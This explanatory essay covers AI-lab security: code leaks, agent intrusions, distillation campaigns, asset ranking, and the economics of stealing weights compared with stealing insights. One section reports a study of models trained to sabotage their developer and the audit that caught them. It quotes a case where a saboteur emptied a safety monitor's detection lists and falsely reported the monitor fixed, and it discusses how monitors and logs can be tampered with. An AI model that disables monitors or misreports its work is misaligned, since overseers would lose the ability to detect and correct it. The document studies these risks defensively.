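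Most of it was the "harness", the software around the model that directs its use of other tools and limits its behaviour. Readers also found dozens of features that Anthropic appeared to have finished but not released. According to the website Live in the Future, one part defended against distillation by adding fake tool definitions to requests, to spoil the data of any competitor copying Claude Code's outputs. A competitor who knows about the fakes can try to filter them out.

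The leak did not include model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The company blamed human error in packaging the release. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, and that Anthropic denied this. A similar mistake in February 2025 had exposed an early version of Claude Code and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems.

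Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. GitHub disabled over 8,100 repositories after a copyright complaint, and Anthropic soon narrowed the complaint to just under a hundred repositories. By then a programmer had used OpenAI's Codex to help rewrite the core of Claude Code in another language. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that this version, Claw-Code, became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. Its makers say it contains none of Anthropic's files.

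Trend Micro found that within 24 hours criminals had also set up fake downloads of the "leaked" code that stole the passwords of people who installed them. The victims were curious outsiders, but a developer's own engineers might also install such a download out of curiosity.

Commentators disagree about how much the leak hurt Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* treats it as seriously damaging because AI-written versions spread faster than anyone could remove them. Paul Price, a security specialist, called it "more embarrassing than detrimental", since the weights and training data stayed secret. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a post on an AI forum, makes much the same argument as Price. Paz was more worried that details of internal systems would help skilled attackers get around Anthropic's safeguards.

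Price's view fits the known facts better. A leaked copy of a harness loses value as its maker improves the original, and anyone who studies the product can see much of its design. But the leak is little evidence of how dangerous it would be for someone to get into the repository or the release system, because it didn't let readers change the code. An intruder who could publish a new version could have sent malicious code to the companies that use Claude Code.

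### Twelve hours in the business software

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded earlier that year by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through sales, human resources and IT software that Anthropic buys from other companies. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

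Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of these systems, including business contact details and some basic account records, but said it had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Cathedral's researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to the company's account in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

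Anthropic runs a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws, but it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

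Both companies had something to gain from their versions of events. Cathedral sells AI-driven security, and one of its founders had reportedly been involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion sound small. Neither has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't check how close the agents came to anything more valuable.

One route failed over several days and another succeeded in 12 hours, which supports the engineers' view that attackers will take the easiest one. It is less clear whether the easier route led to the model. Some IT systems can reset passwords or create accounts, which could let an intruder into many other systems, but public reports don't establish whether the ones Cathedral entered could do so. Cathedral stopped short of the source code, but if it limited its own access, as it says, a spy might have been able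 to go further.

### Agents with an insider's permissions

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. An AI agent that writes code needs to read the repository, run programs and submit changes, and it may use an engineer's login to do so. A security team should therefore treat its permissions as an insider's, whatever the team thinks of the agent's intentions. OpenAI's agents needed stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face in July, according to The Record, while a coding agent working inside its own company already has some credentials.

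An agent can also have access to more information than any employee. Suppose ten research teams each keep one secret from the others, and all ten use an assistant that can read everything. An attacker who takes over the assistant gets all ten secrets, rather than the one they would get from a single researcher's account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant may carry information between compartments, which could happen even if nobody attacks it. A company could instead give each team its own copy that can read only that team's files and shares no memory with the other copies.

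At Anthropic, Claude models generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and help judge whether new models are safe. If one version of Claude had a hidden inclination to sabotage the company, it might be both doing the work and checking it.

### Three saboteurs and a two-hour audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's checks would catch such a model before release. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew the company's code, told it to sabotage Anthropic's work, and recorded its responses to real internal tasks. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning from these records and trained new models on the rest, so that the new models would sabotage the company without being told to.

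This produced three models trained to sabotage. Two learned from a model instructed to be subtle, and one of those also trained on invented documents that gave Claude a motive. The third learned from a model instructed to do as much damage as possible. Two harmless models served as comparisons.

An automated auditing agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were which, and he identified all five correctly. He was more than 97% sure that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company, and put the chance below 50% for each harmless model.

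On its own, the auditing agent would have caught only the most destructive saboteur. It had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost in its summaries and average scores. For example, if 1,980 conversations score 3 for bad behaviour and 20 score 10, the average is 3.07, barely above 3. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

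The harmless models made the saboteurs harder to identify because they misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three. In another way the test was too easy, because the saboteurs also damaged some coding projects unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditors more chances to catch them.

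The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. A more careful model might make only mistakes that look honest, or behave well whenever it suspects a test. Treutlein and colleagues say that auditors might then have to compare a model's average performance across many tasks, which their automated agents don't yet do well. The result is good evidence that Anthropic would notice a reckless saboteur, but it gives little reason to relax an agent's permissions after it passes an audit.

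### Logs that an intruder can't edit

In one test conversation, a message asked a saboteur model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, and the error output showed that it had run out of memory. The monitor searched models' outputs for phrases associated with deception or with avoiding shutdown. The saboteur replaced both lists of phrases with empty ones and reported that it had fixed the service. The monitor would then run without crashing but find nothing, so a busy engineer might well have believed the report.

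In the study, even a harmless model gave a false and misleading report when it acted as a monitor. So a company that uses AI models as monitors has to check their reports against something else, such as the original logs.

Monitors and logs both need some secrecy, because someone who steals a monitor can learn what it misses, and logs can contain private or secret material. Tampering is usually worse than theft, because the company relies on monitors and logs to discover every other kind of attack. In the earlier example, a 200-day theft of weights had about a 13% chance of success when the daily chance of detection was 1%. If the thief disables the monitor after 50 days and nobody notices, the chance of success rises to about 61%, because the thief risks detection only during those 50 days.

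The usual way to protect logs is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine, where the monitored system can add entries but can't change or delete them. Staff who run that machine should not also run the systems it records. Neither measure helps if an intruder stops the entries at their source, so the company also needs an alarm for when entries suddenly stop arriving. An agent also should not be able to approve its own changes to a monitor, even when the repair is urgent.

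### When almost everything scores ten

Five of the six systems in the example scored 10 by reach. A real company has thousands of systems, and if it follows every possible link, it may find that nearly all of them eventually lead to the weights. Nearly all of them would then share the top score, which wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix first.

Engineers can rank assets more usefully by including the chance that an attacker succeeds at each step. Suppose an attacker who controls the company chat has a 20% chance of finding a working password for the build server, then a 50% chance of changing the training program unnoticed, and then an 80% chance of changing the weights as intended. Suppose also that an attacker who controls the deployment tool has a 90% chance of replacing the weights.

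The developer multiplies the next system's score by the chance of reaching that system, and uses the result if it is higher than the score for contents. The training program scores 8 (80% of 10), and the build server scores 4 (50% of 8). The chat scores only 0.8 by this method, so it keeps its contents score of 3.

| System | By reach alone | With the chance of success | After isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
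| Model weights | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deployment tool | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Training program | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Build server | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Company chat | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Payroll | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The engineers' reply to the objection, shown in the last column, is that a company can shorten the list by cutting links. Here the developer also builds the training program on a second, separate server and runs the program only if the two versions match. The attacker's chance of changing the program through the build server then falls to 5%. Two-person approval for the deployment tool lowers the chance there to 30%. Only the weights and the training program still score above 3.

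The chances are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating its own. They also change as attackers improve. A forgotten password in an old chat message was fairly safe when a person had to read years of conversation to find it, but an AI agent can search all those messages in minutes.

Passwords are easy to replace, but that is a weak reason to rank them near the bottom, because a new password doesn't undo what an intruder did with the old one. If the intruder added a backdoor to the training program, it will still be there after everyone changes their password.

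Isolation has drawbacks. A coding agent that can see only one project can't trace a fault into another, and an engineer who has to wait for a second person's approval will look for a way around it. As the number of connections falls, each remaining one also becomes more important to protect. If every change to the training program has to pass through one checking service, an attacker who takes over that service can tamper with the program without access to the build server.

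## The case for guarding fewer assets

Nearly every defence a developer adds slows somebody's work, and sceptics doubt that this is worth it for most assets. Ideas leave with departing staff and in published papers. Rivals discover others independently, and anyone with an account can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions. If the sceptics are right, strict secrecy across a whole company delays rivals only briefly, and a developer would do better to guard a few assets well.

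### Secrets that fit in a sentence

The most pessimistic sceptics think that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by a strong state, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, calls them "security doomers". He disagrees with them in his early 2025 essay, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, but takes their reasons seriously. For example, Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government. An AI company also has to defend code, data and hardware that come from many suppliers, and its staff may resent even routine measures such as a second login step.

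Competition limits how much security a developer can adopt. Brundage thought that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company in that position could not sustain a security measure that halved the speed of its research or drove researchers to a rival. Requiring a security clearance would exclude many foreign researchers whom American developers depend on. Brundage calls the cost of some extreme measures "potentially infinite", because they could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect.

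Secrecy may also fail without a leak. In September 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and about four months later DeepSeek published a similar approach with its R1 model. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's model.

He would therefore give up on keeping most algorithmic secrets, since a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. But he would protect the weights of the most capable models, which are too large to remember and which few employees need to handle directly. He compares them to the private keys that secure internet traffic, which billions of people depend on but hardly anyone has to handle.

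Aschenbrenner also noticed how easily people can reveal a method in conversation, and concluded that companies should secure their methods immediately. Brundage is less worried about such leaks because an idea is useful only to someone with the chips to apply it, and governments can control chips. That argument weakens as methods improve, because rivals then need fewer chips. Brundage's preference for guarding weights is also not entirely independent of RAND's, since Nevo commented on his essay.

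### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival that distills a model avoids most of the developer's security measures, because it trains on answers that the developer sells to customers. It may collect finished answers, records of the model using tools over many steps, or the reasoning the model writes while working on a problem. Developers increasingly hide or summarise that reasoning because it is good training material. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than models trained on summaries.

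A rival can also use the model to grade answers or write tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as an RL grader by having it score answers against written criteria. A company that closely guards its own graders and RL environments may therefore be selling a partial substitute for them through its public product.

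Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, from the company's own research, that distillation can bring large gains in reasoning, coding and tool use. Distillation can also help a model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the answers collected from the original model contain little about those subjects, and it does not transfer that model's safeguards.

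Distilled copies don't gain the original model's full ability either. According to a White House memo of April 2026, reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the copies fall short of American models but sell for less. Copying a model's behavior also doesn't teach a distiller how the developer trained it, so the distiller has to copy the next model too. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

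### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude. By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven developers. The table gives the minimum counts it published for six firms.

| Developer | February account | September account |
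|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |

The counts cover different periods and different activities. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the totals don't show how many.

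On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy.

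The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first release, but those updates don't explain how it could have copied GPT-5 by the middle of the year.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), saying the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" and threatening countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The three firms that Anthropic accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

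Outsiders can't easily check the accusations because only the American companies can see their own logs, and those companies have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers said in July there was no good evidence that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model. The case against Moonshot has grown since then. Anthropic published its account of the firm's methods in September, and OpenAI made its own accusation at the end of that month, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

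OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the campaign's operators obtained hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption or reaching a database. Townsend (2026) writes in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that in October researchers reported a flaw in OpenAI's service that let reasoning traces move between models and could have made distillation cheaper.

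Fortune (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 close to Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. People disagree about how Moonshot got there, but the sceptics' argument applies either way. If Moonshot used distillation, protecting Claude's weights did not prevent it, and if Moonshot relied on its own research, protecting Anthropic's methods did not prevent that either.

### Fewer people checking the work

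Secrecy slows research partly because fewer people can help. Brundage points out that an employee who loses access to the weights may contribute less, and that dividing up information leaves fewer people looking at each problem. RAND's experts agreed that the strictest measures are also very expensive.

Mistakes also last longer when outsiders can't check a result. Nief and colleagues could look for the limits of subliminal learning because Cloud and colleagues had published their experiment. A company that had kept the discovery secret might have spent months defending against the wrong threat.

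Safety findings lose much of their value if only one company has them. Any developer could reconsider its data filters after reading the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues. Attackers could read the paper too, so publishing it carries a risk, but hiding the result would have left every other developer's customers exposed.

Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation also makes outside scrutiny harder. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. An agent whose reasoning is hidden may do more damage before anyone stops it.

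Independent safety testing can also look a lot like distillation. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts that concentrate on a few abilities, which would also describe many tests for dangerous abilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If a company mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator would be testing altered answers that ordinary customers never see, and might not find out. The company could exempt evaluators it knows, but this would give it more control over who can test its models.

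Openness also has more direct benefits. China's Ministry of Commerce says that Chinese open-source models are available to companies worldwide and help American ones with research and development. The ministry is defending its country's industry, but its claim about American companies is accurate. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune, and the coding company Cursor also built on Kimi. Brundage, who wants the best weights heavily guarded, also sees many benefits in making some models open.

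### How much delay is worth buying

Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how much it slows the developer down. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that works at the developer's normal pace. If the developer's secrets leak, its lead falls to two months and stays there. If the developer keeps its secrets, it starts with the full six months but loses some of that lead each year because secrecy slows its research.

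| Slowdown from secrecy | Lead lost each year | Time until the developer would have been better off with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 6 years 8 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 25% | 3 months | 1 year 4 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 8 months |

The numbers are invented, but judging by them, the sceptics seem to be right about drastic company-wide measures and wrong about mild ones. Even measures that slow work by 50% could be worthwhile for a few months, for example while a government prepares for a model that can help make biological weapons, though it would make more sense to apply them to one project than to every researcher.

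Distillation is also a limited argument against guarding weights, because it works only on models that outsiders can use. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. A developer's most powerful unreleased model has no public answers to copy, so a thief would need the weights.

Public models also have some defences. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to models it thought were less well protected. According to O'Shei, OpenAI reports that in its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But attackers will look for methods that the tests didn't include. Lawfare doubted in the spring that the White House's plan would deter Chinese developers, and the much larger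 campaigns that Anthropic reported afterwards suggest it was right.

### Open to readers, closed to editors

The sceptics' case is about theft, and almost none of it applies to tampering. Even if a rival could rediscover a training method, the developer would still need to stop the rival from changing its own copy. Anyone could read LiteLLM's code, but attackers caused harm in March 2026 by publishing an altered version. A company that gives away its model still has to make sure that people download the version it approved.

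Distillation creates a new opening for tampering, because a firm that trains on a competitor's answers lets the competitor influence its model. The competitor can exploit this by altering the answers it gives to suspected distillers.

Brundage's short list of things to protect from theft includes the weights of the most capable models and weights trained on very sensitive data or used for very sensitive tasks. He would also keep some algorithmic secrets for a limited time. He wants ordinary good security throughout the company, which would cover the passwords that give access to the weights. For the most sensitive models, several people would have to approve any transfer out of the data centre. Companies and governments would share the tools that make this possible, so that each developer doesn't have to invent them. Held-out evaluations also belong on the list, since a test soon stops working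 once it is published.

Brundage would protect user data at least from criminals and other non-state attackers. A leak of private conversations harms people who had no say in how the company weighed secrecy against speed, and a rival's discoveries don't make those conversations any less private. The distillation campaigns exposed some private conversations. Anthropic says the customer requests that DeepSeek passed to Claude included working passwords for a Russian government database.

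## What the order depends on

People rank a developer's assets differently because they disagree about how much a thief gains, how long a secret stays valuable, who is likely to attack and whose losses matter. They often agree about how each attack would work.

### Stolen weights and stolen insights on one scale

Effective compute can be used to compare stolen weights with stolen insights. It is the physical computing power used to train a model, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much the developer gets out of each unit of that power. A company that doubles its efficiency can train an equally good model with half the computing power.

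*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. The estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to test results from more than 200 language models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency rises almost threefold a year, though the 95% interval of 5 to 14 months allows anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The physical compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster, at fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Multiplying the two rates gives about 15-fold growth in effective compute each year.

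Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power and uses methods that are a year out of date and therefore a third as efficient. Its effective compute is 1/10 × 1/3, or 1/30 of the leader's. If it steals the leader's insights, it rises to 1/10. If it steals the weights, it immediately has a model as good as the leader's. But a year later the leader has 15 times as much effective compute, so the stolen model is at 1/15 of the leader's new level. The rival that stole insights is still at 1/10, provided that its computing power grows as fast as the leader's and its researchers improve the stolen methods at the same pace.

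The weights are worth more than the insights at first, but less later. The table shows how the result changes with the rival's computing power. The fractions are shares of the leader's effective compute.

| Rival's computing power | No theft | Stolen insights | Stolen weights, at once | Stolen weights, a year later | Time until the insights are worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of the leader's | 1/6 | 1/2 | Level | 1/15 | 3 months |
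| 1/10 | 1/30 | 1/10 | Level | 1/15 | 10 months |
| 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/100 | Level | 1/15 | 20 months |

Competitors should therefore prefer insights if they are well equipped and weights if they are not. The insights would take longer to become useful than in the table, because the thief still has to train a model with them. The rival in the middle row may also fall back to a year behind, in which case the stolen insights would lose their whole advantage within that year and the copied weights would be worth more throughout.

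The growth rates are uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, a stolen copy would still be at 1/7.5 of the frontier after a year, and for the rival in the middle row, the insights would take about 14 months to overtake the copy.

Faster progress in methods would have the opposite effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now estimates around tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, the rival would start at 1/100 and stolen insights would still lift it to 1/10, while a stolen copy would fall to 1/50 within a year.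 All of these numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and that his own study assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false.

Stolen weights become more valuable if the model can do AI research. Suppose it doubles the speed of research for anyone who has it, so that the leader's efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. A rival that starts at 1/30 of the leader's efficiency would fall to 1/90 in a year without the model, but could stay at 1/30 with a stolen copy and enough chips to run it. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that weights matter most once models can do a researcher's job.

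### Secrets that only work at scale

The table is based on the assumption that a method helps a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is wrong for some of the most important methods. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements from 2012 to 2023. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100. The trend Ho and colleagues had estimated implied a factor of 22,000.

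Much of the gap comes from methods that save more computing power as models get bigger. The best example is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 2023 budgets, the switch to early transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 350.

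A thief with few chips would gain less from such a secret. Suppose the leader's latest methods triple efficiency at the leader's scale but improve it only 1.5-fold at a tenth of that scale. Stealing them would raise a rival at the smaller scale from 1/30 to only 1/20 of the leader's level, measured by the computing power the old methods would have needed. A stolen copy of the weights carries the full benefit because the leader trained it at full scale. A year later, it would be at 1/15 of the leader's level, still slightly ahead of what the rival could train with the stolen methods.

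This evidence comes from very small models, with no more than 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Most of the other improvements they tested worked about equally well at every model size in the study. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, where a small team may be able to make full use of a stolen trick.

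Other researchers suspect that the valuable secrets lie in training data rather than algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued that most of the measured algorithmic progress came from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

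If that holds for frontier models, a developer should guard its methods for choosing and filtering text more closely than its model designs. But Patel and Han also used small models, which they think benefit more from careful filtering than large ones do. They add that better recipes may have been valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, an effect that a small experiment can't measure.

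Larger experiments could settle much of this. The leading developers probably know how their own methods behave at different scales, but if they published the results, thieves would learn which secrets to steal.

### How many months a theft saves

A stolen model saves a rival, at most, the time the rival would have needed to match it. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. At 15-fold growth a year, a developer seven months behind has about a fifth of the frontier's effective compute. The rival at 1/30 in the example is about 15 months behind, which is further than China's best developers have usually been.

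Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones depend on what people measure. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The two findings are compatible because a small difference in scores can represent months of work.

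Moonshot's Kimi K3 divided opinion in the same way. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described it as having "all but erased" the American lead, and cited a test of front-end coding in which it beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. British and American government testers then found it far behind on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That finding is weakened by CAISI's reliance on a single benchmark of 41 tasks to estimate Kimi's hacking ability. The gap may also be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

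How much a criminal or terrorist would gain from stealing a model depends on how far it is ahead of the best model that anyone can download. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Data Insights* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months by October, so a stolen model would save a hacker more time than it would save someone who wanted a general assistant. These figures cover only models that testers could use. A developer's unreleased models may be further ahead, in which case a thief would gain more by taking one.

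The advantage from an individual method can last for a much shorter or longer time than these averages. DeepSeek published its approach to reasoning models about four months after OpenAI demonstrated one. If methods improve threefold a year, four months of progress is an improvement of only 1.4 times. But a rule that researchers published in 2020 led developers to train models that were too large on too little text, and nobody published the correction until 2022. Ho and colleagues calculate that the correction cut the computing power needed for a frontier model by a factor of two to four. A company that found the mistake early and kept quiet might have had that advantage for nearly two years.

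A developer could measure how long its secrets last by recording when it discovers each method and when the same idea appears in someone else's paper or product. After a few years, it would know which kinds of secret last long enough to justify strict protection, though it would still struggle to tell an independent discovery from a leak.

### Who would steal or alter what

An asset that is very valuable to one attacker can be useless to another. The table lists the most likely targets of five kinds of attacker, judging by what each could use and by the incidents so far.

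| Attacker | Would most want to steal | Would most want to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Credentials, user data, paid access to models | Software packages, to spread malicious code |
| Rival firms | Algorithmic insights, graders, training plans | Very little, because discovery could ruin them |
| States | Weights of the most capable models; insights, if they have the chips to use them | Training data, weights and code, to plant a backdoor or cause delay |
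| Insiders | Insights they can remember, and any files they can open | Training runs, system prompts, the loyalties of a model |
| The developer's own agents | Credentials, details of graders, possibly their own weights | Graders, monitors, the training of their successors |

A developer that mainly fears criminals should start with credentials and user data. A developer that fears a hostile state has to rank model weights and training data much higher, and one that relies heavily on AI agents should worry about its graders and monitors.

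However, a company can't plan for just one row. Criminals may sell a stolen password to a state, and a state may recruit an insider. As AI tools improve, gangs may become able to steal weights that only a state could steal today.

Better records of attempted attacks would narrow this disagreement. Each developer sees only the attacks on its own systems, but pooled reports would show what intruders look for once they are inside.

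### The company, the country and the public

The order also depends on whose losses count. Thiergart distinguishes two losses that occur when weights are stolen. The company loses very expensive intellectual property, and everybody loses control over who uses the model and for what. She considers the second much greater, but only the first appears directly in a company's accounts.

The rank of a safety classifier that blocks help with biological weapons depends more on the ranker's priorities than that of almost any other asset. A company that cares only about profit should rank it near the bottom, because it is cheap to replace and worth little to a competitor. A government that cares only about its country's lead in AI would also rank it low, because a foreign developer couldn't use it to build a better model. But someone who cares about public safety should rank it near the top, especially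 for protection from tampering, because it may be the main thing preventing millions of users from getting dangerous instructions.

The theft of RL environments could hurt the developer and its country but would harm few members of the public.

Research can't settle whose losses should count, but governments can change which losses a company has to care about. If a developer is liable for the damage when its classifier fails, harm to the public costs it money. Even without such a law, a developer has a commercial reason to prevent disasters, since it would lose customers if its model helped cause one. But a company may give little weight to a disaster that is unlikely in any given year, or to one so large that it could never pay for the damage.

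### "AI 2027", twenty months later

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is one of the few attempts to put dates and numbers on these thefts. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, as AI systems take over AI research. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) estimated how well each company would protect its weights and algorithmic secrets.

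Dean split RAND's security levels into two scales, one for weights and one for secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching grade from stealing them within two months. For secrets, it must keep the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most useful kilobytes of research information from the past month. Dean expected secrets to be much harder to protect, partly because a thief needs to move so little data. The forecast puts the difference in data at about a million times, but its own figures, one kilobyte a month for secrets and two terabytes for weights, give a ratio of two billion.

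In the scenario, China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, and the US government then helps the company reach level 5 by the end of that year. The predicted date of the theft has not arrived yet, but the dates of several earlier predictions have.

| Forecast for 2026 | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By December the leading American company is at level 3 for weights and level 2 for secrets | Nobody has published an audit. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 |
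| China stays about six months behind | Close to Epoch AI's average of seven months |
| China starts to merge its AI companies into one national project around the middle of the year | No sign of it. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and others are still separate developers |
| By December the leading Chinese company protects its weights at level 3 | Mostly wrong, since leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have open weights |
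| By December, 20 of the 2,000 American staff with access to key secrets are leaking them | Unknown. The few public court cases can't confirm or refute it |
| Sabotage slows American research by 1% and Chinese research by 2% | No public evidence |

The forecast has been most accurate about the gap between the two countries and least accurate about Chinese secrecy. Dean had expected China to become secretive out of fear of American sabotage.

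The estimate of 20 leaking employees is based on an assumed rate of 1%. Dean started from 0.5%, which the forecast describes as roughly the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, and raised it as governments took more interest in AI. Ten participants polled at a security workshop gave, on average, a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 carefully chosen researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person. If each researcher posed the same independent risk, the rate would be about 0.36%. The lower figure makes sense for people who have passed strict checks, but a poll of ten people is weak evidence for either number.

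In a larger poll, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. They were attending a workshop on AI security, so they may have been more worried than other specialists, but they may also have known more about how weak the defences were.

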